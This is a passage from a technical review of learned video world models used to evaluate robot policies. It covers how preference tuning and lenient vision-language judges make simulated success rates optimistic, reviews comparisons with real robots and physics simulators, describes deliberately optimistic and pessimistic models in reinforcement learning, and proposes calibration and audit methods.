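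| 20, 40, 80, 60 (best two swapped) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 points |

The tuned simulator in the middle row overstates success by 34 points on average but still has a correlation of 0.96. A developer who only wants to find the best policy could use it. It would badly mislead someone deciding whether a policy that actually succeeds 60% of the time is ready for a kitchen, because it puts the success rate at 92%. The last simulator has the smallest absolute error but is the only one that ranks the wrong policy first.

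The signed error can be near zero despite mistakes about individual rollouts. In DreamTrue, missed successes nearly cancelled out false successes.

### When the ranking survives

Tuning a world model toward success keeps policies in the right order within any one starting situation. A policy that is at least as good as another in every situation therefore also ranks at least as high on average. If each policy is better in some situations, their order on average can reverse.

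Suppose policy A succeeds half the time in every situation. Policy B always succeeds in 55% of situations and always fails in the rest, perhaps because it can't handle dark cups. B is better on average, 55% to 50%. With a one-point reward for success and β = 0.5, A's success rate in the simulator rises to 88%, while B's stays at 55% because its outcome in each situation is certain. A ranks above B for any β below about 5, so even very mild tuning reverses the order.

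A still scores far higher than B if B's outcomes are not certain. If B succeeds 99% of the time in its good situations and 1% of the time in its bad ones, the simulator gives it a success rate of 58%. The curve from true to tuned success rates bends downward, so when two policies have the same true average, the simulator gives a higher score to the one whose success rate varies less across situations. A tuned simulator therefore favours policies that are mediocre everywhere over policies that master some situations and fail in others.

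Even when the simulator ranks two policies correctly, detecting the difference may take far more rollouts than it would on the robot. Policies that succeed 80% and 85% of the time in every situation would score 96.7% and 97.7% in the simulator at β = 0.5. Telling them apart reliably would take about 900 trials of each policy on the robot and about 4,800 in the simulator.

### Comparisons with real robots

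No study has yet compared a simulator's policy scores before and after the simulator was tuned toward success. Existing comparisons show how learned simulators score policies inaccurately for other reasons, mainly their training data.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) chose a hard test, predicting whether a policy's grasp will hold. They note that this is much harder than seeing whether the policy follows instructions. They trained 18 policies on demonstrations of varying number and quality, and ran each one 20 times on a real arm and 50 times in each simulator. Scores from their own simulator correlated with scores on the real arm at r = 0.88.

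That simulator learned from autonomous "play". A vision-language model proposed an instruction based on the scene on the table, and a VLA policy tried to carry it out. Slightly odd wording in the instructions made the policy's behaviour more varied. The robot could run for up to eight hours without supervision and produced 30 hours of recordings that included slips, collisions and missed grasps.

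For comparison, Yin and colleagues trained the same model on six hours of human demonstrations. Its most common mistake was hallucinated success, and its scores agreed less well with the real ones. Training on six hours of robot play instead reduced the image error (LPIPS) on missed grasps from 0.080 to 0.066, but barely changed it on successful grasps, from 0.084 to 0.082. Recordings of people playing freely with the objects were also varied, but they produced the worst policy evaluations, possibly because people move so differently from the policies.

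A correlation of 0.88 may be close to the best that this experiment could show. With 20 trials, a policy that works half the time can easily score 30% or 70%. If we assume that the policies' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points, chance variation in the two sets of trials would limit even a perfect simulator to a correlation of about 0.91.

ProWorld shows how much a correlation can leave out. Wang and colleagues tested three policies on four tasks and found r = 0.95 and ρ = 0.94, far above Ctrl-World (0.33 and 0.26) and Cosmos 3 Nano (0.67 and 0.54). They made the simulated failures in their training data by replaying successful demonstrations with the arm shifted to one side and keeping the replays in which the object hardly rose. These failures made up 10% of the final training mix.

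Without the failures, the correlation was already 0.93, so they seem to have added little. The lines that Wang and colleagues fitted to the results give a different impression:

| Real success rate | Predicted, no simulated failures | Predicted, with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

At a real success rate of 20%, the failures halved the overestimate, from 14 points to 7. They also made strong policies score slightly too low. In both columns, the overestimate is largest for the weakest policies, as it was in GroundedDream's unaligned simulator.

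Chance in the real trials may explain part of this pattern. Wang and colleagues made 200 real runs, about 17 for each combination of policy and task, so some of the lowest real rates are low through bad luck, and an accurate simulator would predict higher ones. Under the same assumption about true rates as before, a perfect simulator would give a line with a slope of about 0.85, close to the 0.82 they found with failure data. Luck doesn't explain the difference between the columns, though, because both use the same real trials.

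Google DeepMind's simulator instead underestimated success rates. The Gemini Robotics Team built it by fine-tuning the video model Veo 2 on robot data, and tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks. The simulator still ranked the policies well. The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the simulator predicted fairly well which changes would reduce performance most (r = 0.86, MMRV = 0.06), but it again predicted too few successes.

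One possible reason is that generated rollouts sometimes contain errors that keep a policy from finishing its task. Jeon and colleagues describe a policy that picks up the right object, but the object disappears before the policy can place it. Under yes-or-no scoring, which the Gemini Robotics Team used, such a rollout counts as a failure. If these rollouts are common enough, they can outweigh false successes, and the simulator will look pessimistic even though it still shows some policies succeeding where they would fail in reality.

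This also matters when the Veo simulator is used to search for unsafe behaviour in edited scenes. The team reproduced some of that behaviour on a real robot. A pessimistic simulator would waste some time by raising false alarms, but an optimistic one could hide real accidents.

### Comparisons with hand-built simulators

SIMPLER, which Li and co-authors introduced in 2024, takes the older approach of having engineers build the scene in a physics simulator. The Gemini Robotics Team notes that such simulators need a realistic model of every object and simulate soft ones poorly. Matching the simulated view to the real camera can take experts months, and the team cites SIMPLER's careful green-screening as an example.

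Hand-built simulators avoid two sources of optimism. Their physics comes from equations, so a shortage of recorded failures or a rater's preference can't make a cup rise after the robot misses it. They also track the position of every object, so they can check success without a judge watching the video. Their friction or contact forces can still be wrong, and policies may do better or worse in them than in reality, but an engineer can inspect and change those settings.

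Two groups have used another hand-built simulator, LIBERO, as the reference for learned ones. Their results measure agreement with LIBERO rather than with a real robot, but trials in LIBERO are easy to run and their outcomes are certain.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe an early version of WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. Its training data included runs of a policy, OpenVLA. They evaluated OpenVLA on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions to create policies that were not in the training data. GPT-4o judged the generated video.

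| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| Unaltered, Object | 72% | 56% |
| Unaltered, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| Unaltered, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Noise 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Noise 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Noise 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator underestimates familiar policies, overestimates unfamiliar ones and preserves their relative rankings. The ranking holds among the noisy policies, but not when the unaltered policy is included. The unaltered policy averages 67% success in LIBERO and 42% in the learned simulator. The policy with the least added noise succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the learned simulator. The noisy policies' scores have standard errors of about 15 points, so the 8-point lead could be due to chance. Even so, a developer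 comparing the two in the learned simulator could not have told that the unaltered policy succeeded about seven times as often in LIBERO.

The rate of false successes also seems to depend on how a policy fails. If the simulator and judge counted all the real successes of the least noisy policy, they must also have counted about 45% of its failures as successes. The same calculation gives 23% and 12% for the two noisier policies. A little noise probably leaves the gripper close enough to the object for the simulator to complete the grasp, while a lot of noise sends the arm too far away.

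Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement in *PrimeSim*. They ran each of eight policies, with success rates from 29% to 85% in LIBERO, from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in their learned simulator. A small image classifier trained on LIBERO frames judged success. PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly, with r = 0.99 and an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. Two independent sets of 300 trials would differ by about that much by chance alone.

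Training a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps raised its success rate in LIBERO from 61.7% to 73.2%. PrimeSim's estimates were 60.1% and 71.9%, so the gap between its estimates and the LIBERO results did not widen over this short run.

Their comparison model is a direct counterexample to the idea that learned simulators flatter policies. It is a version of the video model Wan 2.2, which its developers fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial tasks. It had a respectable correlation of 0.91, but underrated the three strongest policies:

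| Success in LIBERO | Success in the Wan 2.2 simulator | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 12.0 points |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 12.7 points |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 18.3 points |

The best of the three policies got the lowest score. If a simulator misses a fixed share of successes, the strongest policies lose the most points because they succeed most often. Davies and colleagues point out that such a simulator is a poor tool for choosing between checkpoints, since the choice is usually among the best few.

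### Lenient and harsh judges

All these scores depend on the judge as well as the simulator. Jeon and colleagues replaced the usual yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 5, partly to avoid penalizing policies for broken video. A completed task earns 5. If the simulation breaks down during contact with the object, the policy still gets 3 or 4, while an approach without contact gets 2.

With this scale, the scores of eight policies correlated with their results on RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots, at r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970. Yes-or-no scoring lowered ρ to 0.922. With only eight policies, that difference amounts to swapping the order of about two more pairs of adjacently ranked policies.

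However, the GPT-4o judge scored rollouts too high, averaging about one point above human scorers on about 100 of the same rollouts. In some clips the scene hardly changed, yet GPT-4o described a completed task and gave a 4 or 5. This bias barely affects the correlation if it raises every policy's scores equally, but it would matter to anyone who took the scores at face value.

The scoring rules may also make the results more optimistic. A policy gets 3 points when the video breaks at the moment of contact, whether or not its grasp would have held. GPT-4o also scores the two halves of each rollout separately and the higher mark counts, so an overrated half is more likely to set the final score.

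In another experiment, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft cabin and a mine tunnel. The policies never ran on real robots in those places, but their simulated scores there still correlated with the original RoboArena results at 0.97. The scores evidently reflected which policies are better in general, so a high correlation can arise without an accurate forecast for any particular scene.

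GPT-4o looked much stricter in the tests by Quevedo and colleagues. It recognised 95% of successes in recorded LIBERO clips and 81% in clips of a real robot, and rarely marked a failure as a success. But those clips showed what had really happened, and the two studies used different prompts and scales, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of generated video. Still, a judge that does well on real footage may not be strict with a simulator's output.

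*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges directly on generated video. People labelled 468 clips from six robot datasets as complete or incomplete, and several vision-language models judged the same clips. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-14B called too many clips successful, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B called too many failures. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time, but its completion rates correlated only weakly with the human ones (r = 0.287), and that correlation could easily be chance.

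The bias in Qwen3-VL-8B matters for preference tuning because the judge that provides RoboAlign-R1's success reward was trained from a variant of that model. This further training, on scored videos, may have reduced the bias.

Khose and colleagues found that combining judges with opposite biases didn't solve the problem. A calculation with invented numbers suggests why. A lenient judge passes 95% of successes and 40% of failures, and a harsh one passes 60% and 5%. Their average pass rate is correct for a policy that succeeds half the time, but it is 34% for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time and 67% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. The biases cancel only at 50%, and the judges' mistakes still make good and bad policies look more alike.

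Judges and simulators may both be optimistic because their training data contains few failures. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that most general-purpose reward models for robots learn from expert demonstrations, where progress is easy to label from 0 to 1. Failed attempts are harder to label because progress can rise and then fall, so developers tend to leave them out. The reward model then has to score failures unlike anything it trained on, and any false positives inflate the policy's score.

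To address this, Liang and colleagues also train the reward model to compare pairs of videos that share an instruction. Some pairs contain an expert run and a failed one, some include a video of a different task, and some include a successful video that the researchers partly rewound, so that the robot seems to undo its work. They report a 32% relative improvement over earlier models in telling successful runs from poorer ones. The preferences are based on known outcomes rather than on what looks good, so these comparisons can make a judge better at recognising failure.

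### How the errors combine

Let s be a policy's true success rate. The simulator shows a share h of its failures as successes and a share m of its successes as failures. The judge then passes a share t of the rollouts that show success and a share f of those that show failure. The score is

f + (t − f) · [ h + (1 − m − h) · s ].

With h = 20%, m = 10%, t = 90% and f = 15%, this comes to 30% + 0.525s. A policy that never succeeds scores 30%, one that succeeds half the time scores 56%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 77%. These rates are invented, but the pattern resembles ProWorld's, in which weak policies score too high and strong ones too low. A policy that succeeds 63% of the time gets the right score. A developer who checked only that policy on the robot would wrongly conclude that the simulator was accurate.

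The simulator ranks policies in the right order as long as the four rates are the same for every policy, t > f, and h + m < 1. Results from Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the rates often differ between policies. Suppose one policy succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails by narrowly missing the object, and the simulator turns 40% of its failures into successes. Another succeeds 60% of the time and fails by reaching for the wrong object, and the simulator turns only 5% of its failures into successes. Even with a perfect judge, the worse policy scores 70% and the better one 62%. Jeon and colleagues give an example of their simulator correctly reproducing a policy's reach for the wrong object. Good results on policies that differ mainly in how well they follow instructions therefore provide little evidence about policies that differ in how well they grasp.

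The errors can also reinforce each other, especially if a developer uses the same judge to reward the simulator during tuning and then to score policies. For example, with the error rates above, an action that really works half the time shows success in 55% of rollouts before tuning, and the judge passes 56%. With a reward of one point for each pass and β = 0.5, the tuned simulator would show success in 81% of rollouts and the judge would pass 90%. This nine-point gap comes mostly from rollouts that show failure but that the judge wrongly passes, which tuning also makes more common.

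## Models made optimistic or pessimistic on purpose

Some reinforcement learning methods deliberately use a model that overestimates how much reward the agent can earn. This can help if the agent tries the promising action in reality. Suppose a robot has one grasp that works 60% of the time and another it has never tried. If its model wrongly predicts that the new grasp will work 90% of the time, the robot tries it, fails, and lowers the estimate. If the model wrongly predicts 30%, the robot keeps using the old grasp and never collects the data that would expose the mistake.

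### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker built an algorithm around this asymmetry in 1982. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain the problem it solved in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*. An agent fits a model to its experience by maximum likelihood, acts as though the model were correct, and refits it as data arrive. The model eventually becomes accurate about the actions the agent takes, but it can stay wrong about all the others.

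Let J\*(θ) be the highest average reward that any policy could earn if model θ were true. If the agent settles on model θ\* and the real environment is p, then

J\*(θ\*) ≤ J\*(p).

The model correctly predicts what the agent's own policy earns, and the best policy in the real environment earns at least that much. Plain likelihood therefore errs toward models that promise too little. Kumar and Becker corrected for this by choosing the model that maximises

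log-likelihood of the data + α(t) · J\*(θ),

a form given in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020). The weight α(t) has to grow without limit, so that the agent keeps testing promising models it hasn't ruled out. It also has to grow more slowly than the number of time steps t, so that the data eventually outweigh the bias.

Preference tuning also adds a reward to a measure of fit, but its β normally stays fixed. In the version that Mete and colleagues analyse, the penalty for departing from the data grows with n, the number of times the agent has tried an action. Here n/α plays roughly the role of β, although the KL divergence runs in the opposite direction. For an action that has succeeded in 40% of its trials, the biased forecast is 52% with 10 trials and α = 5, and 40.2% with 1,000 trials and α = 10. An untried action gets a forecast of 100%,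 so the agent tries it.

Mete and colleagues prove that the total reward lost while learning grows only with the logarithm of time. Their proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and assumes the agent knows in advance which transitions are impossible.

### Optimism within a confidence interval

Searching over every possible model is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, search only within the error bars of one learned model. Their method, H-UCRL, predicts the next state as

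μ(s, a) + b · σ(s, a) · η(s, a), with every component of η between −1 and 1.

Here μ is the model's average prediction for action a in state s, σ is its uncertainty, and b sets the width of the interval. The planner chooses η together with the actions, as if the agent could choose the outcome within that interval. The robot then carries out the actions, and the model trains on the results.

The uncertainty σ measures only the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If thousands of trials have shown that a grasp works 40% of the time, H-UCRL can barely raise that forecast. Preference tuning toward success would raise it no matter how many trials supported the 40% figure.

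H-UCRL requires a calibrated model, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie inside the interval for every state, action and episode. Curi and colleagues note that neural networks don't generally satisfy this, though developers can recalibrate them. The method also needs a real rollout in every episode. Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, they prove that the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero for Gaussian process models, which have built-in error bars. Their bound on this loss can still grow exponentially with episode length.

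In the H-UCRL experiments, optimism helped most when the reward was hard to find. When the task was to swing a pendulum upright, every method succeeded if there was no penalty for effort. At the highest penalty, only H-UCRL succeeded, while the others left the pendulum hanging to avoid the penalty. On ordinary reaching and pushing tasks, H-UCRL did no better than planning with the average prediction.

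### An optimistic model with a correction

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective. They show that the best model under this objective is

q\*(τ) = p(τ) · R(τ) / E[R],

where τ is a complete trajectory, p(τ) is its real probability, R(τ) is its total reward, and E[R] is the average total reward. This is the exponential tilt used in preference tuning, with log R as the reward and β = 1.

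The tilt's effect depends on how likely success already was. If the reward is 2 for success and 1 for failure, the tilt doubles the odds of success. It raises a 10% chance to 18% and a 40% chance to 57%, but a 90% chance only to 95%. But if the reward for failure is close to zero, even a rare success becomes nearly certain.

The objective corrects for this optimism. In simplified form, the policy receives log R + log(p/q), and the second term penalizes outcomes that are more likely in the model than in reality. In the 40% example, the true average reward is 1.4 and the optimistic model's is 1.57, but the corrected objective equals log 1.4. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that on longer tasks the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true return. They estimate the ratio p/q with a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, so the guarantee holds only if the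 classifier is perfect.

In a small grid world where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction, the trained model made the slips point toward the goal. The agent learned faster than one that trained on the correct dynamics, which supports the idea that optimism helps exploration.

For larger control tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the correction from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. In one of these tasks, the model showed a puck sliding toward the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. Even so, the method roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on all four tasks in a manipulation benchmark. The agents kept collecting data from the real environment, which could correct errors like the one with the puck. Optimism may not explain the manipulation results, though. They suggest that their adversarial training produced a more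 accurate model.

### The worst case within a KL budget

Often a developer has only a fixed set of recordings, or real trials are too dangerous. Without new data, an optimistic error would go uncorrected, so many methods for this situation plan with a pessimistic model.

In one form of robust control, the planner assumes that the real forecast could be any distribution p within a KL divergence of ε from the simulator's forecast p̂. It then plans for the distribution with the lowest average value. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives that distribution with Lagrange multipliers, the method that also gives the tilt in preference tuning:

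p(v) ∝ p̂(v) · exp( −V(v)/β ),

where V(v) is the value of future v and β is the multiplier that enforces the budget. This is the mirror image of preference tuning. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, it *lowers* the log-odds of success by 1/β. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) describes the same kind of distortion in economics, where Hansen and Sargent used it to model people who distrust their own forecasts.

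The developer sets the budget ε, which determines β. The table shows the worst-case chance of success for three forecasts and three budgets (in nats).

| Simulator's forecast | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 19% | 3% |
| 80% | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 97% | 92% | 81% |

The largest divergence budget is the amount needed for preference tuning to raise a forecast of success from 40% to 83%. Using the same budget to make the model pessimistic lowers the forecast to nearly zero.

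If the real dynamics lie within the budget in every situation, the policy will do at least as well in reality as in the worst case. But if a simulator never shows a weak grip slipping, its worst case won't either, whatever the budget.

### Pessimistic models for fixed datasets

Several methods from 2020 to 2022 built pessimism into reinforcement learning from fixed datasets. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

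r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a).

The uncertainty u usually comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same data. The coefficient λ sets the size of the penalty. The main theorem guarantees, roughly, that the learned policy can match any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small.

*MOReL* (2020) makes a sharper distinction. If the ensemble's predictions for an action differ by more than a threshold, the model treats that action as unknown and ends the rollout:

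P̂(HALT | s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is unknown, with a reward of −κ.

For known actions, the model's prediction and the reward stay unchanged. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), a policy's score in this model will be close to its real score when the model is accurate for known actions, its starting situations match the real ones, and the policy rarely reaches the halt state.

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, trains the model as the policy's opponent. The model maximises

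log-likelihood of the data − λ · V,

where V is the value of the current policy inside the model. This is similar to Kumar and Becker's objective with the sign of the reward reversed. Rigter and co-authors reported better results than existing methods on standard offline benchmarks.

Later researchers kept the general approach but found problems with how it measures uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO's theory requires an upper bound on the model's error, while the practical algorithm uses a rule of thumb based on the ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement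 Learning Work* (2025) adapted MOPO's penalty to PPO and applied it to real robots.

An ensemble is also poor at detecting optimism that its members share. If five simulators were all trained on successful demonstrations, or if a developer tuned all five toward success, they may all predict that a bad grasp will work. The disagreement penalty would then be close to zero for a grasp that should be penalized.

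Pessimism can make a policy reject the better action even when the uncertainty estimates are good. For example, suppose a familiar grasp works 60% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a new one works 80% of the time, with an uncertainty of 0.3. With λ = 1, the penalised scores are 0.55 and 0.50, so the policy chooses the familiar grasp and gives up 20 percentage points of success. Without further trials, nobody learns that the new grasp is better. A small enough λ would fix this example, but the policy would also choose more actions that look good only because of model errors.

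### Steering a video simulator toward failure

A simulator can produce pessimistic predictions without being retrained. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches an existing video simulator for plausible futures in which an action goes wrong. With its sampling method, the diffusion model's random starting noise completely determines the video, so the search can find a bad outcome by changing the noise, without altering the robot's actions or the model.

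At each step, the simulator generates a video from noise, and a vision-language model answers a question such as whether the coffee beans spilled. StressDream then adjusts the noise to make the answer indicating failure more likely. Without restriction, this search quickly produces impossible videos, so a second term keeps the noise statistically similar to the random noise the simulator trained on.

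Seo and colleagues first tested StressDream on a simulated car whose steering reverses 20% of the time. Because they knew the true dynamics, they could check which of 5,000 action sequences might hit an obstacle. StressDream found most of the possible collisions with few false alarms, but without the restriction on the noise it also predicted collisions for many safe sequences. They then reversed the objective to search for unusually good outcomes. The predictions stayed roughly within what the car could actually achieve, but became too optimistic when the restriction was removed.

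For robot manipulation, Seo and colleagues used Ctrl-World, further trained on successes and failures from six tasks. They gave it the actions from 100 failed attempts, and people judged the resulting videos. The videos showed failure for 54% of the attempts with ordinary sampling and 94% with StressDream. StressDream also predicted failure for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that many of these were risky movements that happened to work. This is plausible, but it makes the false-alarm rate hard to determine.

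They also used the method to improve a VLA policy. For each task, they took 40 successful demonstrations and steered the simulator toward failure on each one. Demonstrations that still succeeded kept their full weight in training, and the others got a tenth of it. On the real robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 39% for a policy that gave every demonstration equal weight. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain required steering, since weighting the demonstrations by ordinary simulated rollouts might have achieved some of it.

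StressDream can't find failures that the simulator is unable to generate. When Seo and colleagues steered a driving simulator that hadn't trained on collisions, the other car vanished instead of crashing. The search is also slow, taking about 30 minutes for one driving scene on an H100 GPU. And it doesn't produce a success rate. StressDream might find a failure both for an action that fails once in a hundred tries and for one that fails half the time, so a developer would still need ordinary rollouts to tell them apart.

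### When a deliberate tilt is safe

The safety of making a model deliberately optimistic or pessimistic depends on whether real trials correct its forecasts before anyone relies on them, and on whether the developer knows how large the bias is. Kumar and Becker's method and H-UCRL depend on real trials. Robust control can do without them if it allows for errors at least as large as the simulator's real ones. *Mismatched No More* uses real data to estimate the bias and subtracts its effect from the policy's reward.

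A preference-tuned simulator could meet the same standard. If engineers use it only to suggest grasps and then test each one on the robot, its optimism mainly wastes trials. If they use its success rates in place of real trials, nothing corrects the forecasts. They also can't work out the size of the error from β alone unless training reached the theoretical optimum. In that case, tilting the model the opposite way with the same reward and β would restore the original forecasts exactly.

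Real trials are a reasonable way to correct optimism only when failure does little harm. A robot can learn about a bad grasp by dropping a plastic cup, but a self-driving car can't learn about collisions by having them on the road. For the car, a developer needs a simulator trained on recorded or staged failures, and some pessimism is worth accepting.

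## Checking and correcting a tuned simulator

To find out whether tuning has made a simulator optimistic, a developer needs a copy from before the tuning. A high rate of false success in the tuned model could come from the training data, the tuning or the judge, and the developer can't tell which from the tuned model's videos alone.

### An audit in five steps

1. Keep the untuned model. Also make a control copy by training it further on the same footage with its original loss, for as many steps as the tuning takes.
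2. Collect action sequences with known outcomes, including successes and failures from the same starting situations. Someone has to execute every altered sequence, since many alterations that ought to cause failure don't.
3. Generate videos of these sequences with every version. Ask people who don't know which version made each video whether it shows success.
4. Repeat the tuning at several values of β. When β is very small, the length of training matters more, so save checkpoints along the way too.
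5. Run a weak policy and a strong policy on the real robot and in every version of the simulator.

The developer can use the labels from step 3 to calculate the share of failures that each version shows as successes (false successes) and the share of successes that it shows as failures (false alarms). Both rates are necessary, because a simulator with few false successes can still have many false alarms. On LIBERO-10, Xu and colleagues found a false-success rate of 2.5% and a false-alarm rate of 99%. With several videos per sequence, the developer can also calculate AUROC and check calibration.

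The next table shows how tuning could change a simulator that initially shows success in 20% of rollouts for each failing sequence and 70% for each successful one. The starting figures are invented.

| Version | False successes | False alarms | Success–failure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 30% | 50 points |
| Tuned toward success, β = 1 | 40% | 14% | 46 points |
| Tuned toward success, β = 0.5 | 65% | 5% | 30 points |
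| More pessimistic about every action | 8% | 54% | 38 points |
| Ignores the actions | 45% | 55% | 0 points |

Tuning is the likely cause of optimism if false successes rise and false alarms fall, if both changes grow as β shrinks, and if the control copy shows neither change. If the untuned simulator already has as many false successes as the tuned one, the developer should look at the data instead. If the control copy also gets worse, the extra footage is probably the cause.

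Some of the failing sequences may have failed through bad luck, which makes every version of the simulator look too optimistic. The comparison still works because the same bad luck affects the results before and after tuning. Using the same sequences for both versions also makes a small test more informative. Suppose each version generates one video for each of 100 failing sequences. Only the tuned version shows success on 18 of them, only the untuned version does on 6, and the two agree on the rest. If tuning made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

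The real trials in step 5 help distinguish a tilt from ordinary mistakes by the simulator or judge. A tilt toward success raises the scores of both weak and strong policies, while fixed error rates usually raise the scores of weak policies and lower those of strong ones. A developer who tests only one policy can't tell the two patterns apart.

Ordinary sampling will miss failures that tuning has made very rare. StressDream, a method from Seo and colleagues, could help find them by searching the simulator's random noise for plausible bad outcomes. If the search finds a slipping cup in the untuned version but not in the tuned one, tuning may have removed that failure altogether.

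### Calibrating a dynamics model

Researchers worked on calibrating learned simulators well before preference tuning was applied to them. Their main tool is the proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecast of the true probability. Examples include the log loss used in likelihood training and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower Brier scores are better. For an action that works 40% of the time, a forecast of 40% gets an average Brier score of 0.24, while a forecast of 83% gets 0.42.

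A reliability curve shows where a simulator's forecasts are wrong. The developer groups actions by forecast success rate and plots each group's forecast against how often those actions actually worked. A calibrated simulator's points lie on the diagonal. If tuning at β = 0.5 has shifted an accurate simulator, actions it forecasts to work 83% of the time will actually work 40% of the time.

The share of sampled rollouts that show success is only an estimate of a video simulator's underlying forecast. If that forecast is 50%, the noise from sampling only eight rollouts adds about 0.03 to the simulator's Brier score. A simulator that has collapsed to a single outcome has no such noise, so the raw score favors it. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li, Jia and Chen, 2026) uses a "fair" Brier score, which corrects for the number of samples.

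Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made recalibration a step in training. After each round of real experience, they set some data aside and train the simulator on the rest. They compare its forecasts with the held-out outcomes and fit a small function that converts each forecast probability into the observed frequency. For yes-or-no outcomes, a popular choice is Platt scaling. In one form, it replaces the forecast's log-odds L with aL + b and fits a and b to the data. The agent then plans with the corrected forecasts as it collects the next round of experience.

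In one experiment, a planner ordered perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador, using sales records for 100 popular items. Without recalibration, it ordered too little. Recalibration cut stockouts from 5.4% to 2.8% of units shipped but raised waste from 1.0% to 2.2%. Total losses fell from 20,506 units to 16,793, or about 18%, although the paper's text gives the figure as 14%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated planner came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps, using half as many samples as the previous leading method.

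Malik and colleagues prove that a policy's value under calibrated dynamics equals its true value. The result is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee good choices between actions. They point out that uncalibrated forecasts can still work if they rank the actions correctly. Their method corrects each number in the predicted state separately, and they list high-dimensional predictions as a limitation. With a video simulator, recalibrating the probability of success makes more sense than recalibrating the pixels.

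A simulator calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated when the data change. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls this a challenging open question and uses an ensemble as a practical substitute. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues train a group of small predictors alongside the DreamerV3 simulator. They discard imagined rollouts in which the predictors disagree unusually strongly at too many steps, and also reward the agent for exploring where the predictors disagree. In the CARLA driving simulator, the reward rose from 375 to 476, but the measured intensity of crashes also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064.

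Disagreement of this kind could easily miss the effect of preference tuning. The small predictors learn from recordings, so they could still agree about a familiar grasp after tuning has changed the simulator's forecast for it. Comparing their forecasts with the tuned simulator's would be a better test.

### Simulators that report their own uncertainty

Some recent video simulators mark the parts of a prediction that are likely to be wrong. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) present C³, a method that adds a small network, or probe, to the video model. The probe uses the model's internal features to estimate, for each small piece of the compressed video, the probability that the prediction falls within a chosen distance of the real recording. They train the probe with proper scoring rules. In one clip, the simulator showed a robot picking up a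 carrot that had appeared from nowhere, and the probe marked that area as uncertain.

C³'s confidence estimates were well calibrated on held-out recordings, but they were only a rough guide to the size of an error. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for another. The theoretical guarantee covers only data like the training data, but the probe also flagged errors in 50 real runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects and grippers.

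*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar probe to choose training data. The probe has 8.2 million parameters, compared with 2.3 billion in the simulator it reads. Tasks with higher predicted error get a larger share of the training recordings, and unreliable-looking parts of a frame can get more weight in the loss. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes uncertainty part of video generation. Its model predicts one next frame and a map of how uncertain each region is, then samples varied content mainly in the uncertain regions. If such a map wrongly marked a cup's rise as certain, the model would rarely generate a video in which the cup fails to rise.

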